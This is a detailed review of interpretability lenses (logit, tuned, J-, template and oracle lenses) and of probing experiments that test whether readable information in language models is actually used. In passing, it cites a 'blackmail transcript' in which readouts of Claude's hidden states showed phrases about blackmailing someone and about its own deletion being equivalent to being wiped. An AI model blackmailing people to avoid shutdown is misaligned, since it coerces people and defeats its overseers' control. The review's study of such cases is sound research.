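The vocabulary restriction also complicates a popular claim about multilingual models. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that language models process text in other languages through English representations in their intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the J-lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The readouts also included the word "Chinese". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long"). They similarly concluded that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and keeps a separate record of the language it has to answer in.

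Nanda worries that results like these may be spurious. He expects the vectors for a word and its translation to be very similar, differing mainly by a component for the language. English vectors may also be a little longer because English tokens are more common, which would give them an advantage in the ranking.

A toy model with two coordinates, one for bigness and one for language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), shows the effect:

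$$w_{\text{big}} = (1.2, 0.6), \qquad w_{\text{大}} = (1, -0.5).$$

The state (1, 0) contains bigness and no language. "Big" scores 1.2 and 大 scores 1, so the English word ranks first. Even at (1, −0.1), which leans slightly towards Chinese, "big" still scores higher, at 1.14 against 1.05 for 大.

The swap does not answer this objection, because if "big" and 大 share most of their direction, exchanging "big" for "long" also changes the shared part, and the Chinese answer changes with it. The experiment is good evidence that Claude uses a representation of bigness, but it would have come out the same way if that representation belonged to no particular language. Nanda still thinks, on balance, that the results suggest English is Claude's default, and he guesses that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

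He and colleagues found a further problem, which is that English and Chinese J-lenses can give top tokens in different languages for the same prompt. On Qwen3.5-9B, the most common script among the top tokens across the layers was Latin with the lens fitted on English and Chinese with the lens fitted on Chinese for 39 of 80 prompts. This split was less common when they fitted each lens on 300 texts instead of 100, and it did not occur on control prompts whose answers were digits or names with the same token in both languages. Different scripts don't fully explain the problem, because lenses fitted on English and German also gave different top tokens on 27% to 87% of prompts, depending on the layer and the number of fitting texts.

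This means we can't infer the language of the computation directly from the language of the tokens in the list. It doesn't show that Qwen works in Chinese, or in no language, and it applies only to lenses fitted to a corpus. The plain logit lens isn't fitted to a corpus, but Nanda's point about long vectors applies fully to it.

Latin letters in a readout may not be English. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger", "kaduva", into Devanagari, the logit lens showed pieces of the Malayalam word in Latin spelling ("ka", "adu" and "va") in the middle and upper layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found such romanised pieces in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B for all five target scripts they tested. Llama 3's tokenizer may account for some of this, since it has whole tokens for many Latin fragments but splits Devanagari into bytes.

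Their interventions avoid that problem by not reading tokens. They took Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters, averaged the hidden states for each version, and used the difference between the averages as a steering direction. Adding it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B made the model answer in Latin letters while largely preserving the meaning, and it usually worked on languages and scripts that weren't used to construct it. So the model has a direction that controls script more or less independently of content, which fits Nanda's description of a shared concept with a separate component for the language.

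Some evidence also supports treating Latin script as special. Copying the activity of five attention heads from a run in native script changed the output from Latin letters to Devanagari. The researchers found no comparable small group for Latin output, which seemed to come from weak contributions across the model. They read this as a hint that Latin script is the default and that other scripts need a dedicated mechanism. Defaults may also vary with training. Gurgurov and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues (2025) on Japanese models, which alternated between English and Japanese representations depending on the target language.

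### Vectors for longer words

Giving the lens a larger vocabulary can close some of these gaps. The obvious way would be to measure how a small change in the hidden state affects the probability of a whole word such as "photosynthesis". But computing that gradient would require sampling the word's earlier pieces first, because the model produces the word piece by piece and the probability of each later piece depends on the ones before it.

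Gurnee and colleagues therefore construct the vectors differently, in what they call the template lens. They start with about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages on varied topics that lead naturally to $w$ and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the hidden states at the last position to get $\mu_w$. The vector for $w$ at that layer is then

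$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes whatever all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot from passage to passage anyway. What remains is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from contexts where it isn't.

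There is a mathematical reason to expect this to resemble a J-lens vector. According to Stein's lemma, if $x$ is a Gaussian variable with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a differentiable function, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

Let $x$ be the hidden state and $g(x)$ the probability that $w$ comes next. The left side of the lemma is an average gradient, which is close to what the J-lens computes for a single token. The right side averages centred hidden states, weighted by how likely $w$ is, which is close to the template. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than one of them, so the lemma makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

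The template lens works fairly well. It read "blackmail" from the state that had given "black" and "ext", and it put "photosynthesis" near the top on the prompt that had given "phot". When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not change the answer this way.

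Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on 126 multi-step questions whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The J-lens reliably placed single-token intermediates in its top ten but did much worse as intermediates got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's pieces did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts followed the same pattern. At least some J-lens swaps therefore fail because of the vocabulary, since a better vector for the same concept makes the swap succeed. Repeating the number-word swaps with templates for "three" and "four" would help distinguish the two explanations for their failure.

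Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers. This is expected, because its vectors come from contexts in which the model is about to say a word, and they also pick up anything else those contexts share. A few words kept appearing near the top of the list where they were irrelevant, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. In the final layer, where the readout should be easiest, the model's actual next word was in the top ten only 67% of the time, even counting only words that had a template. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

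### Descriptions in phrases and sentences

Nobody can list every phrase in advance, so the oracle lens, also by Gurnee and colleagues, generates them. The researchers built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 using two additional models. They first trained a reconstructor to turn any phrase into something like a template vector. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train an oracle, which takes a hidden state and outputs a set of phrases. The reward depended on how well a nonnegative combination of the phrases' vectors reproduced the state. After training, the combination accounted for 31% of the variance on average, measured after the same kind of rescaling used for the templates.

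The results can be quite specific. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail transcript, the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". On faulty code, they included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. Such phrases express relations that are missing from a list of tokens.

At most positions, the oracle's phrases look like continuations of the text. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they often read like comments on the situation. When an email in the blackmail transcript announced that the AI system would be wiped, one of the oracle's phrases at the email's timestamp was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The continuations that Haiku wrote from that point contained nothing similar. Gurnee and colleagues presume that the difference between positions comes from the hidden states, because the training gave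 the oracle no reason to treat boundaries differently.

That is a reasonable argument that the states differ in some way, but it is weaker support for the exact wording. The oracle is a language model and has learned what people usually write about blackmail and faulty code. Several phrases may have vectors that reproduce the state almost equally well, and the reward does little to favor the accurate one. Another phrase from the same readout, "Expose his affair and", implies an actor, a victim and a method, but a state might support only one of the three.

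Other methods generate descriptions of hidden states without using phrase vectors. Patchscopes, a framework by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), copies a hidden state into a second prompt and prompts the model to generate a description of it. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about a hidden state, using examples with known answers. A natural-language autoencoder has one part that writes a description of the state and another that tries to rebuild the state from the description alone.

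Methods that describe hidden states in sentences can all express "prompt injection" or a relation between two people. They take much more compute to run or train than a J-lens, and Gurnee and colleagues warn of an additional risk that they will confabulate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the hidden state. Like a lens, a model that has learned to describe hidden states can produce output for any vector, even noise. Its output is harder to distrust than a lens's list of fragments because it comes in complete sentences.

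A natural-language autoencoder trains its writer, which describes a hidden state in words, together with its reconstructor, which rebuilds the state from that description, so the two can develop a private code. The writer might add "the user is angry" to every description of a certain kind of state, whether or not anyone is angry, and the reconstructor could learn to use those words as a label. The reconstruction would improve while the description became less true. The oracle lens limits this by fixing the meaning of every phrase before the oracle starts to learn. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it therefore confabulates less, but they infer this from the design and give no error rates for either method. With this restriction, the oracle lens reconstructs hidden states considerably less accurately than the autoencoders do.

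## Tests of readouts against known values

Researchers can score a readout only if they know which word it should contain. Early tests of the logit lens used the model's own next token, which is the easiest to know because the model outputs it.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens's distribution at each layer with the model's final distribution, on samples of 16.4 million tokens. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other open models. On one sample passage, it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token at that position. The hidden state does contain the input token, so this isn't exactly an error, but a reader who expected a prediction of the next token would misinterpret it.

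The logit lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. This bias was measured by averaging each token's probability over the whole dataset, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. Errors that vary from text to text tend to cancel out in these averages, so a difference between them mostly reflects a consistent preference for certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4 to 5 bits. The same comparison between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family that differ 75-fold in size, gives 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias and predicted the final output better on every model family tested.

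Predicting the output is a strange test, though, for a tool that people use to find unspoken steps.

### Three lenses on hidden intermediates

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests directly for unspoken intermediate steps. It uses six sets of prompts: multi-step facts, associations, questions in several languages, order-of-operations arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. Each prompt has a known intermediate value that is a single token, does not occur in the prompt and differs from the output.

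For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens to every layer at one chosen token position. An intermediate counts as found at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@$k$ is the share of intermediates found. They scored each lens by the area under the curve of pass@$k$ against the logarithm of $k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. Moving an intermediate from rank 100 to rank 10 therefore raises the score as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

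The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step facts and associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and found almost nothing on associations and poetry.

The association prompts and the poems show why the tuned lens is poorly suited to finding intermediates. The researchers read the association prompts at a full stop and the poems at a line break, where the next token has little to do with the intermediate. The tuned lens tends to predict the output early, so it misses the intermediate at these positions. On the prompt whose intermediate was "Mars" and whose answer was "red", it ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but output predictions ranked above it.

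The ranking changed when the researchers scored the same lenses on agreement with the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth. The J-lens was worst, and through most of the network it did worse than the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's low agreement desirable, which seems right if the aim is to find intermediates. The accuracy of a lens is therefore defined only relative to what it is supposed to find.

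In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does, but almost all of the difference comes from its constant vector, $b_\ell$. Removing that vector made the two lenses' readouts nearly identical. The vector is the same for every text, so almost none of the tuned lens's advantage at those layers came from information in the hidden state.

The pass@$k$ score is more relevant than next-token accuracy, but it is lenient. In a model with 60 layers, a top-ten criterion counts a match anywhere among 600 entries as a success, and the other 599 entries don't affect the score. At $k = 10$, a lens that listed "spider" once among hundreds of irrelevant words would score as well as one that listed "spider" and a few closely related words throughout.

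### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda and two colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, as he reports in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. They fitted their J-lens on 25 texts instead of a thousand, which probably matters little because the J-lens beat both other lenses on Claude even when fitted on as few as ten. They also had to write new prompts, since Qwen is a weaker model and cannot do everything Claude can.

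The baselines included the logit lens and the rank of the answer token in the J-lens readout. The answer's rank is a useful check because, if the answer ranks above the intermediate wherever the intermediate appears, the J-lens may only be predicting the output.

The multilingual and typo results replicated. The scores for associations looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success, because the dataset accepted only one correct word per prompt and the examples he inspected had relevant words ranked much higher than others. That is a reasonable judgement, but he made it after seeing the readouts, and a more lenient answer key would help any lens. Poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate. He suggests that his team may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable at these tasks. It is also possible that the J-lens simply works less well on Qwen, and the scores can't separate these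 explanations. (Multi-step facts looked weakly positive until the team tried swapping concepts, which complicated the result.)

The team summarised each set by the harmonic mean of the intermediates' ranks, which also needs careful interpretation because it depends mostly on the best ranks. If a lens ranks one intermediate first and another ten-thousandth, the harmonic mean is about 2.

A self-described beginner got a much worse result for the J-lens on two small models from 2019, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the median ranks were 220 and 221. The beginner fitted the J-lens on only 30 texts, but refitting it on 150 made no real difference on GPT-2 small.

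The J-lens's loss to the logit lens at next-token prediction is only weak evidence against it, because it isn't meant to predict the next token and also loses at that task in Anthropic's own comparison. The beginner's second test is harder to dismiss. It scored the tokens one to five positions further on, and the J-lens lost at every distance, even though it deliberately includes effects on later positions. Still, later tokens in a text are not intermediate steps in the model's computation, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Neither test shows how often the J-lens would find an intermediate step such as "spider" in a large model, but they give a reason to check the method on a small model before relying on it there.

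Setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ to zero made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but this result was misleading. Only nine different tokens ever came first in the readouts across the 60 prompts, and all nine were filler, such as commas and spaces. Filler is often the correct next token, so a lens that always lists it can score well.

GPT-2 has a built-in bias toward frequent tokens. Its final normalisation adds a constant vector before the unembedding, which gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the hidden state. On a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bonus correlated with log token frequency at r = 0.656, so frequency accounts for about 43% of its variance. Subtracting the bonus at the earliest layer worsened the correct token's median rank from 43 to 910 under the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. GPT-2 has about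 50,000 tokens, so the last figure is worse than chance. The logit lens still ranked the correct token higher than the J-lens did, but much of its apparent accuracy at that layer came from the fixed bonus.

The normalisation in Llama and Qwen models adds no constant, so they don't have this bonus, though longer unembedding rows may still favour frequent tokens.

### Tasks built around a known value

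Natural prompts leave some doubt about what the model computes on the way to its answer, which researchers can reduce by designing the task. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. With the filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on questions of this type rose from 54% to about 72%, so the model was apparently using the extra positions to compute something.

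The researchers then tried to read the intermediate, such as Mozart's age, from the hidden states at the filler positions. They applied the logit lens at each position in the upper half of the layers and subtracted each token's average probability across all examples. This brings tokens that score high on every example, such as commas and spaces, close to zero. They summed the results across layers and positions and ranked the tokens by their totals. In a second version, a language model judge received the top 50 tokens, without the question or the answer, and guessed what the tested model had been reasoning about.

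| Task | Model | Intermediate in top two tokens | In the judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two recalled facts (both needed) | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two recalled facts (both needed) | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| A letter in the name of a city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| A letter in the name of a city or element | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
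| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

A baseline with shuffled tokens scored about 1%, so these hits are not luck, but the test conditions were favourable. For the tasks with numerical intermediates, "top two" means the top two among number tokens, which excludes most competing tokens. The scores also cover only questions the model answered correctly, and DeepSeek got only about 24% of the two-fact sums right even with filler. When it got a sum wrong, both facts were still readable but their sum was missing, which suggests the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

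The judge's contribution is harder to interpret. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek's lists with random ones, the judge's accuracy on two-fact sums fell from 82.3% to 39.2%. They conclude that the judge selects candidates from the list rather than generating its own. The drop supports that for many of the examples, but 39% is high for a list without the correct numbers, which suggests that the judge can often work them out from other words, such as the name of an element. The judge added almost nothing on the systems of equations, which have made-up variable names and offer no such clues.

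A test of location also supports the readouts. Later positions in a transformer get information from earlier ones through stored vectors, and the researchers copied these vectors between pairs of two-fact questions that differed in one fact. Copying the whole filler region moved the other question's answer up by 70 places in the model's ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens most often found the differing fact moved it up by 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up by 12. The lens had therefore found the fact mostly at positions that mattered for the answer.

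The J-lens showed no advantage over the logit lens on these sums. On DeepSeek, both located all three values at the same layers and positions, with accuracies within two percentage points of each other. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the J-lens did substantially better on arithmetic with Claude. The results may differ because the models differ, or because this test considered only number tokens, which hides any benefit from keeping irrelevant words off the list.

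### When the "known" value is not there

Small models trained from scratch allow even tighter control. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied looped transformers, which run a text through the same few layers repeatedly. In their main task, the model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, and must follow the relations in order through an artificial network of entities. It learns only from the final answer, but the researchers know every entity along the route.

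In one of the two designs tested, the logit-lens readout at the answer position matched the correct next entity after every loop, with 100% accuracy, even on inputs longer than any in training. Readouts at the relation positions had low accuracy. In the other design, the entities became readable at the relation positions, one after another. A researcher who read the first model only at the relation positions would have missed a computation that was readable at the answer position.

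The model's design probably contributed to the perfect score. During training, the number of loops matches the length of the input, so the state after five loops resembles the final state for a shorter problem. The logit lens's assumption is therefore nearly true here, unlike in most layers of an ordinary transformer.

Liang and colleagues also found that both designs can reach correct answers without consistently representing every entity on the route, because they exploit shortcuts in the tasks. This is a problem for every test that checks a lens against a known intermediate value, since the researcher knows only the value that one solution would use. If the model took another route, the lens is right to omit that value, but the test counts the omission as an error. A score of 70% could come from a poor lens, or from a perfect lens on a model that uses the expected intermediate 70% of the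 time.

A value can also be present in a form that the model no longer uses. When the researchers took a relation the model was about to use and replaced its state with the same relation's state from two loops later, the model skipped the relation, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding back a single direction that distinguishes unused relations from used ones restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. A test that only identifies which relation the state contains would miss this difference.

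### Controls for a listed word

Most of these scores track only the correct word. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to several models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible but false answers, and tracked both the correct and the incorrect answer through the layers. Both answers had low probabilities at first, then spiked at the same layer. Anyone tracking only the correct answer could easily have mistaken the spike for the moment at which the model recalls the fact.

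The mistake has practical consequences. DoLa tries to make models more truthful by contrasting the final layer's readout with an earlier one. It assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually. Da Silva and colleagues found that on one version of TruthfulQA, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B, which belongs to the family its inventors had tested. It left several other models unchanged and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

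A standard control in probing research, which goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train probes on randomly assigned labels. This measures how well a probe can do without any help from the property it is supposed to detect. The logit lens and J-lens don't learn from labels, but an equivalent control is to look for each prompt's intermediate in the readouts of all the other prompts. Fifty prompts give 2,450 wrong pairings with almost no extra computation. If "spider" is in the top ten for a question about Mars, finding it in the top ten for the question about webs is weaker evidence that the model computed it as an intermediate.

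Running the lens on an untrained network would show how much of a score comes from the set-up. With random weights everywhere, the score should drop to chance. A more revealing test would keep the trained token vectors at the input and output and randomise only the layers between them. The residual stream would still carry the vector for "webs" upwards, and if the output vector for "spider" is similar enough to the final residual vector, the lens could list "spider" even though no layer had computed it.

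The GPT-2 results suggest controlling for frequency by comparing each intermediate with words that are equally common in ordinary text. This would detect a lens that favors common words, but not one that lists everything vaguely related to the prompt. For the spider question, the comparison words should therefore also include some that are as closely related to webs and legs as "spider" is, such as "silk" or "beetle".

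The most direct control is a prompt where the concept should be absent. It can stay close to the original wording without requiring the intermediate concept, for example by asking how many letters the word "webs" has. If "spider" still appears in the readout, that is good evidence that the lens can show concepts the model isn't using. It is weaker evidence that the lens can show concepts the model isn't representing, because the model may well represent spiders whenever it reads about webs.

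A related experiment in the appendices of Gurnee and colleagues shows that a word can reach the top of the J-lens readout because something in the prompt brought it up, even when no task calls for it. Claude had to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on a concept or a sum. In a control condition, the prompt named the target without any instruction to think about it. For both concepts and sums, the target still came first in the readout, at some layer and position, on most trials. The instruction to concentrate raised the rate only modestly. Telling Claude that the target was irrelevant brought the rate well below that of a bare mention, so the readout does respond to more than the words in the prompt.

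### How often a listed word is wrong

Nearly all the scores above measure how often the lens lists a value that the model ought to have in its hidden states. Somebody reading an unfamiliar list needs to know instead how often a listed word corresponds to something in the state. A high score on the first measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the second.

Suppose a lens lists 90% of the words that a state represents and 1% of the words that the state doesn't represent. A researcher checks 1,000 candidate words, of which the state represents five. On average, the lens will list 4.5 of those five and about ten of the other 995. It would score 90% on a test against known values, but more than two-thirds of the words on its list would be wrong.

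The studies give only hints about the real figure. When Brauer and colleagues' method missed the intermediate value, the top tokens were usually another quantity from the same calculation or a number that was off by one. These errors reassure a researcher who knows the correct value, because they show that the lens was reading the right calculation, but a researcher who doesn't know it would find 34 as convincing as 35. Nanda, who expects the J-lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, says he would love to see more data on its reliability and false-positive rate. Collecting that data is harder than scoring known intermediates, because someone has to establish whether the model represents each word on the list.

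## Experiments in which readable and used information come apart

Probes can read information that a model doesn't use. Several years before the J-lens existed, researchers addressed this problem by deleting a property from the hidden states and checking whether the model could still do its task.

### Deleting what a probe can find

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested six properties of words in BERT, an early Google model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. The properties were the word's coarse part of speech, its fine-grained part of speech, its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, the type of name it belonged to, if any, whether it began a phrase, and whether it ended one.

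To delete a property, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict it and removed the directions that the probe used. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left, until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If $W_i$ contains the weights of the $i$-th probe and $P_i$ is the projection that removes its directions, then $W_i P_i h = 0$ for every hidden state $h$, so the $i$-th probe can't distinguish between hidden states after the projection.

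Removing directions can damage a hidden state no matter what they encode, so a control run removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT's predictions were about 94% accurate. (The score is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property deleted from the final layer | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Always guessing the most common label (%) | Word prediction after deletion (%) | Word prediction after random deletion (%) |
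|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but deleting that information slightly raised accuracy. Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of a property that BERT uses. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions. When Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels to the depleted states and retrained the output step, accuracy returned to 97%, so the missing labels can account for the loss. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions,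 and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In a second test, the researchers hid the word from BERT, which lowered its normal accuracy to about 58%. Deleting phrase starts from the final layer then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Deleting them from individual layers lowered accuracy most around layers 5 to 7 of 12. One explanation is that BERT uses the boundaries in those layers to work out the word, and they are left over in the final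 state.

Coarse part of speech had the opposite mismatch in this test. Deleting it did a lot of damage around layer 3, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers.

### Outputs that later layers cancel

A word can also be readable in a middle layer but no longer readable by the last one. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that transformers clear parts of the residual stream to make room for new information. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines this kind of erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model, and explains how it can make direct logit attribution, a method closely related to the logit lens, misleading. Direct logit attribution multiplies the output of a single component, such as an attention head, by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the component promotes. This assumes that whatever the component writes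 stays in the residual stream until the last layer.

Suppose a head in layer 1 adds $2w_{\text{spider}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{spider}}$ is an unembedding row of length 1, and layer 3 removes any component along that direction. Direct logit attribution assigns a contribution of $+2$ to the "spider" logit to the head and $-2$ to layer 3, which correctly sum to zero. But if a researcher deletes the head, layer 3 has nothing to remove, and the final logit is still zero. The head therefore has no effect on the final logit, although the method attributes an increase of 2 to it.

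A logit lens applied between the two layers would list "spider" for the same reason. The J-lens would do better if layer 3 erased the "spider" direction in every text. A small change along that direction would then have no effect on the final state at that position, so the averaged Jacobian would give "spider" a score of zero. If layer 3 erased the direction only in some texts, the averaged score would be reduced but not zero, even for prompts where the direction is erased.

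However, the erased word may still have been useful. Layer 2 could have used "spider" to compute the number of legs before layer 3 erased it. A researcher who looked only at the word's direct effect on the output would miss that use.

### One word, four tasks

Both examples compare different properties or different layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more direct comparison, in which the same word is readable in four tasks but affects the answer in only two.

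Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They paired each passage with four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each case, they swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language at every token of the question.

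For one Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
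| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Gurnee and colleagues describe answering the questions about an author, a greeting and a currency as flexible inference, because the model has to combine the language with what each question asks for. These questions also help rule out the possibility that the swap only pushes Claude towards outputting the word "French", since that would not turn "Peseta" into "Franc".

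The researchers repeated the experiment on eight passages. Claude did all four kinds of task correctly without the swap, and the name of the language appeared in the readouts at similar rates across the tasks. The swap changed the reported language and the flexible inferences on nearly every trial, but had little effect on continuations or on the detection of a switched sentence. So when "Spanish" appears in the readout while Claude continues a passage, the hidden state does represent Spanish, but that representation isn't what keeps the continuation in Spanish.

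Claude has to use information about the text's language to continue it in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues think that it uses a representation outside the J-space for routine processing like this, and the J-space version for reports and flexible inferences. They call the routine processing "automatic" and compare it to tasks that people can do without deliberate attention.

That label needs care, because they also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing independent of the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, and the experiment couldn't confirm it. The claim is testable only if someone can identify automatic tasks in advance, and they acknowledge that they have no way to do this for an arbitrary task.

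Of the two unaffected tasks, the continuation task is more convincing than the detection task. Continuing in French would have been a clear sign that the swap had worked, and Claude didn't do it. In the detection task, Claude could have used both language names and still given the same answer. If its state at the question represented "mostly Spanish, with some French", the swap would turn it into "mostly French, with some Spanish", and the correct answer to whether the passage switches languages would still be "Yes". Replacing both names with a single language would be a better test.

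A contrast this sharp is very unlikely to arise by chance, so eight passages are enough to show that the tasks differ, but too few to show how general the difference is. Even if all eight continuations had stayed in the original language, the data would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about three in ten similar passages behaving differently.

### A line length missing from the readout

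Conversely, a model can use a value that the readout doesn't list. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. To continue a passage in the same format, Claude needs some measure of line length so that it can break its own lines at about the same point. The researchers compared this task with two questions about the same text: how many characters a line contains, and what letter that number starts with when written as a word.

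For one passage, the researchers looked for two-digit numbers and number words among the top three tokens of the J-lens readout at each position. They found none while Claude was continuing the text, although it broke its line at about the right point. When they asked for the length (the answer was "46"), numbers appeared at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter (the answer was "F"), numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never output a number.

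The swap that changed Claude's reported length from 46 to 65 exchanged the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties at every position. The mapping should have turned 46 into 66, so the swap moved the count roughly, but not exactly, as intended. It also changed the answer to the first-letter question from "F" to "S", for "sixty", but did not move the line break. The first-letter question is more informative because the swap inserted numbers and the output changed from one letter to another, so some later step must have used the number to find the letter.

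Results on 11 passages were similar. Numbers almost never appeared in the readouts when Claude continued a passage, were moderately common when it had to report the length, and were most common when it had to find the first letter.

The failed swap during continuation, however, adds little to what the readout already shows. As with the number words, there was almost nothing to swap, so the line break would have stayed in place no matter how the model chose it. The main evidence for a false negative is that the model broke lines correctly, which requires information about length that the J-lens didn't list. That information may not be a count, since a model could instead represent, for example, the space left on the line.

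Further experiments suggest that this pattern is common. In a passage that called for an adjective, Claude predicted "unacceptable" as the next word, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readouts at three positions in the same text. They found similar results for tense, British spelling, tone, formality, and singular or plural, with one example of each. In every case, Claude's next word fitted the property, even when the property's name was missing or rare in the readouts.

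A word can also enter the readout without a matching change in how the model represents the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a piece of JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, which moved "python" up in the J-lens readout. They also built a linear probe that distinguished real Python from other code, and removed the probe's J-space component so that it wouldn't just detect the same word. The instruction barely changed the probe's output, although real Python code changed it strongly.

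The full experiment had 24 texts in each of four categories: programming language, tense, part of speech and capital letters. In every category, telling the model to imagine a property moved the probe by at most about one standard deviation, while texts that had the property moved it by three to six. Past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" remained far down the J-lens list. Searching the list for "python" or "past" would therefore flag Python when the model was only told to imagine it, but miss the past tense in sentences that used it.

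### Counting objects in images

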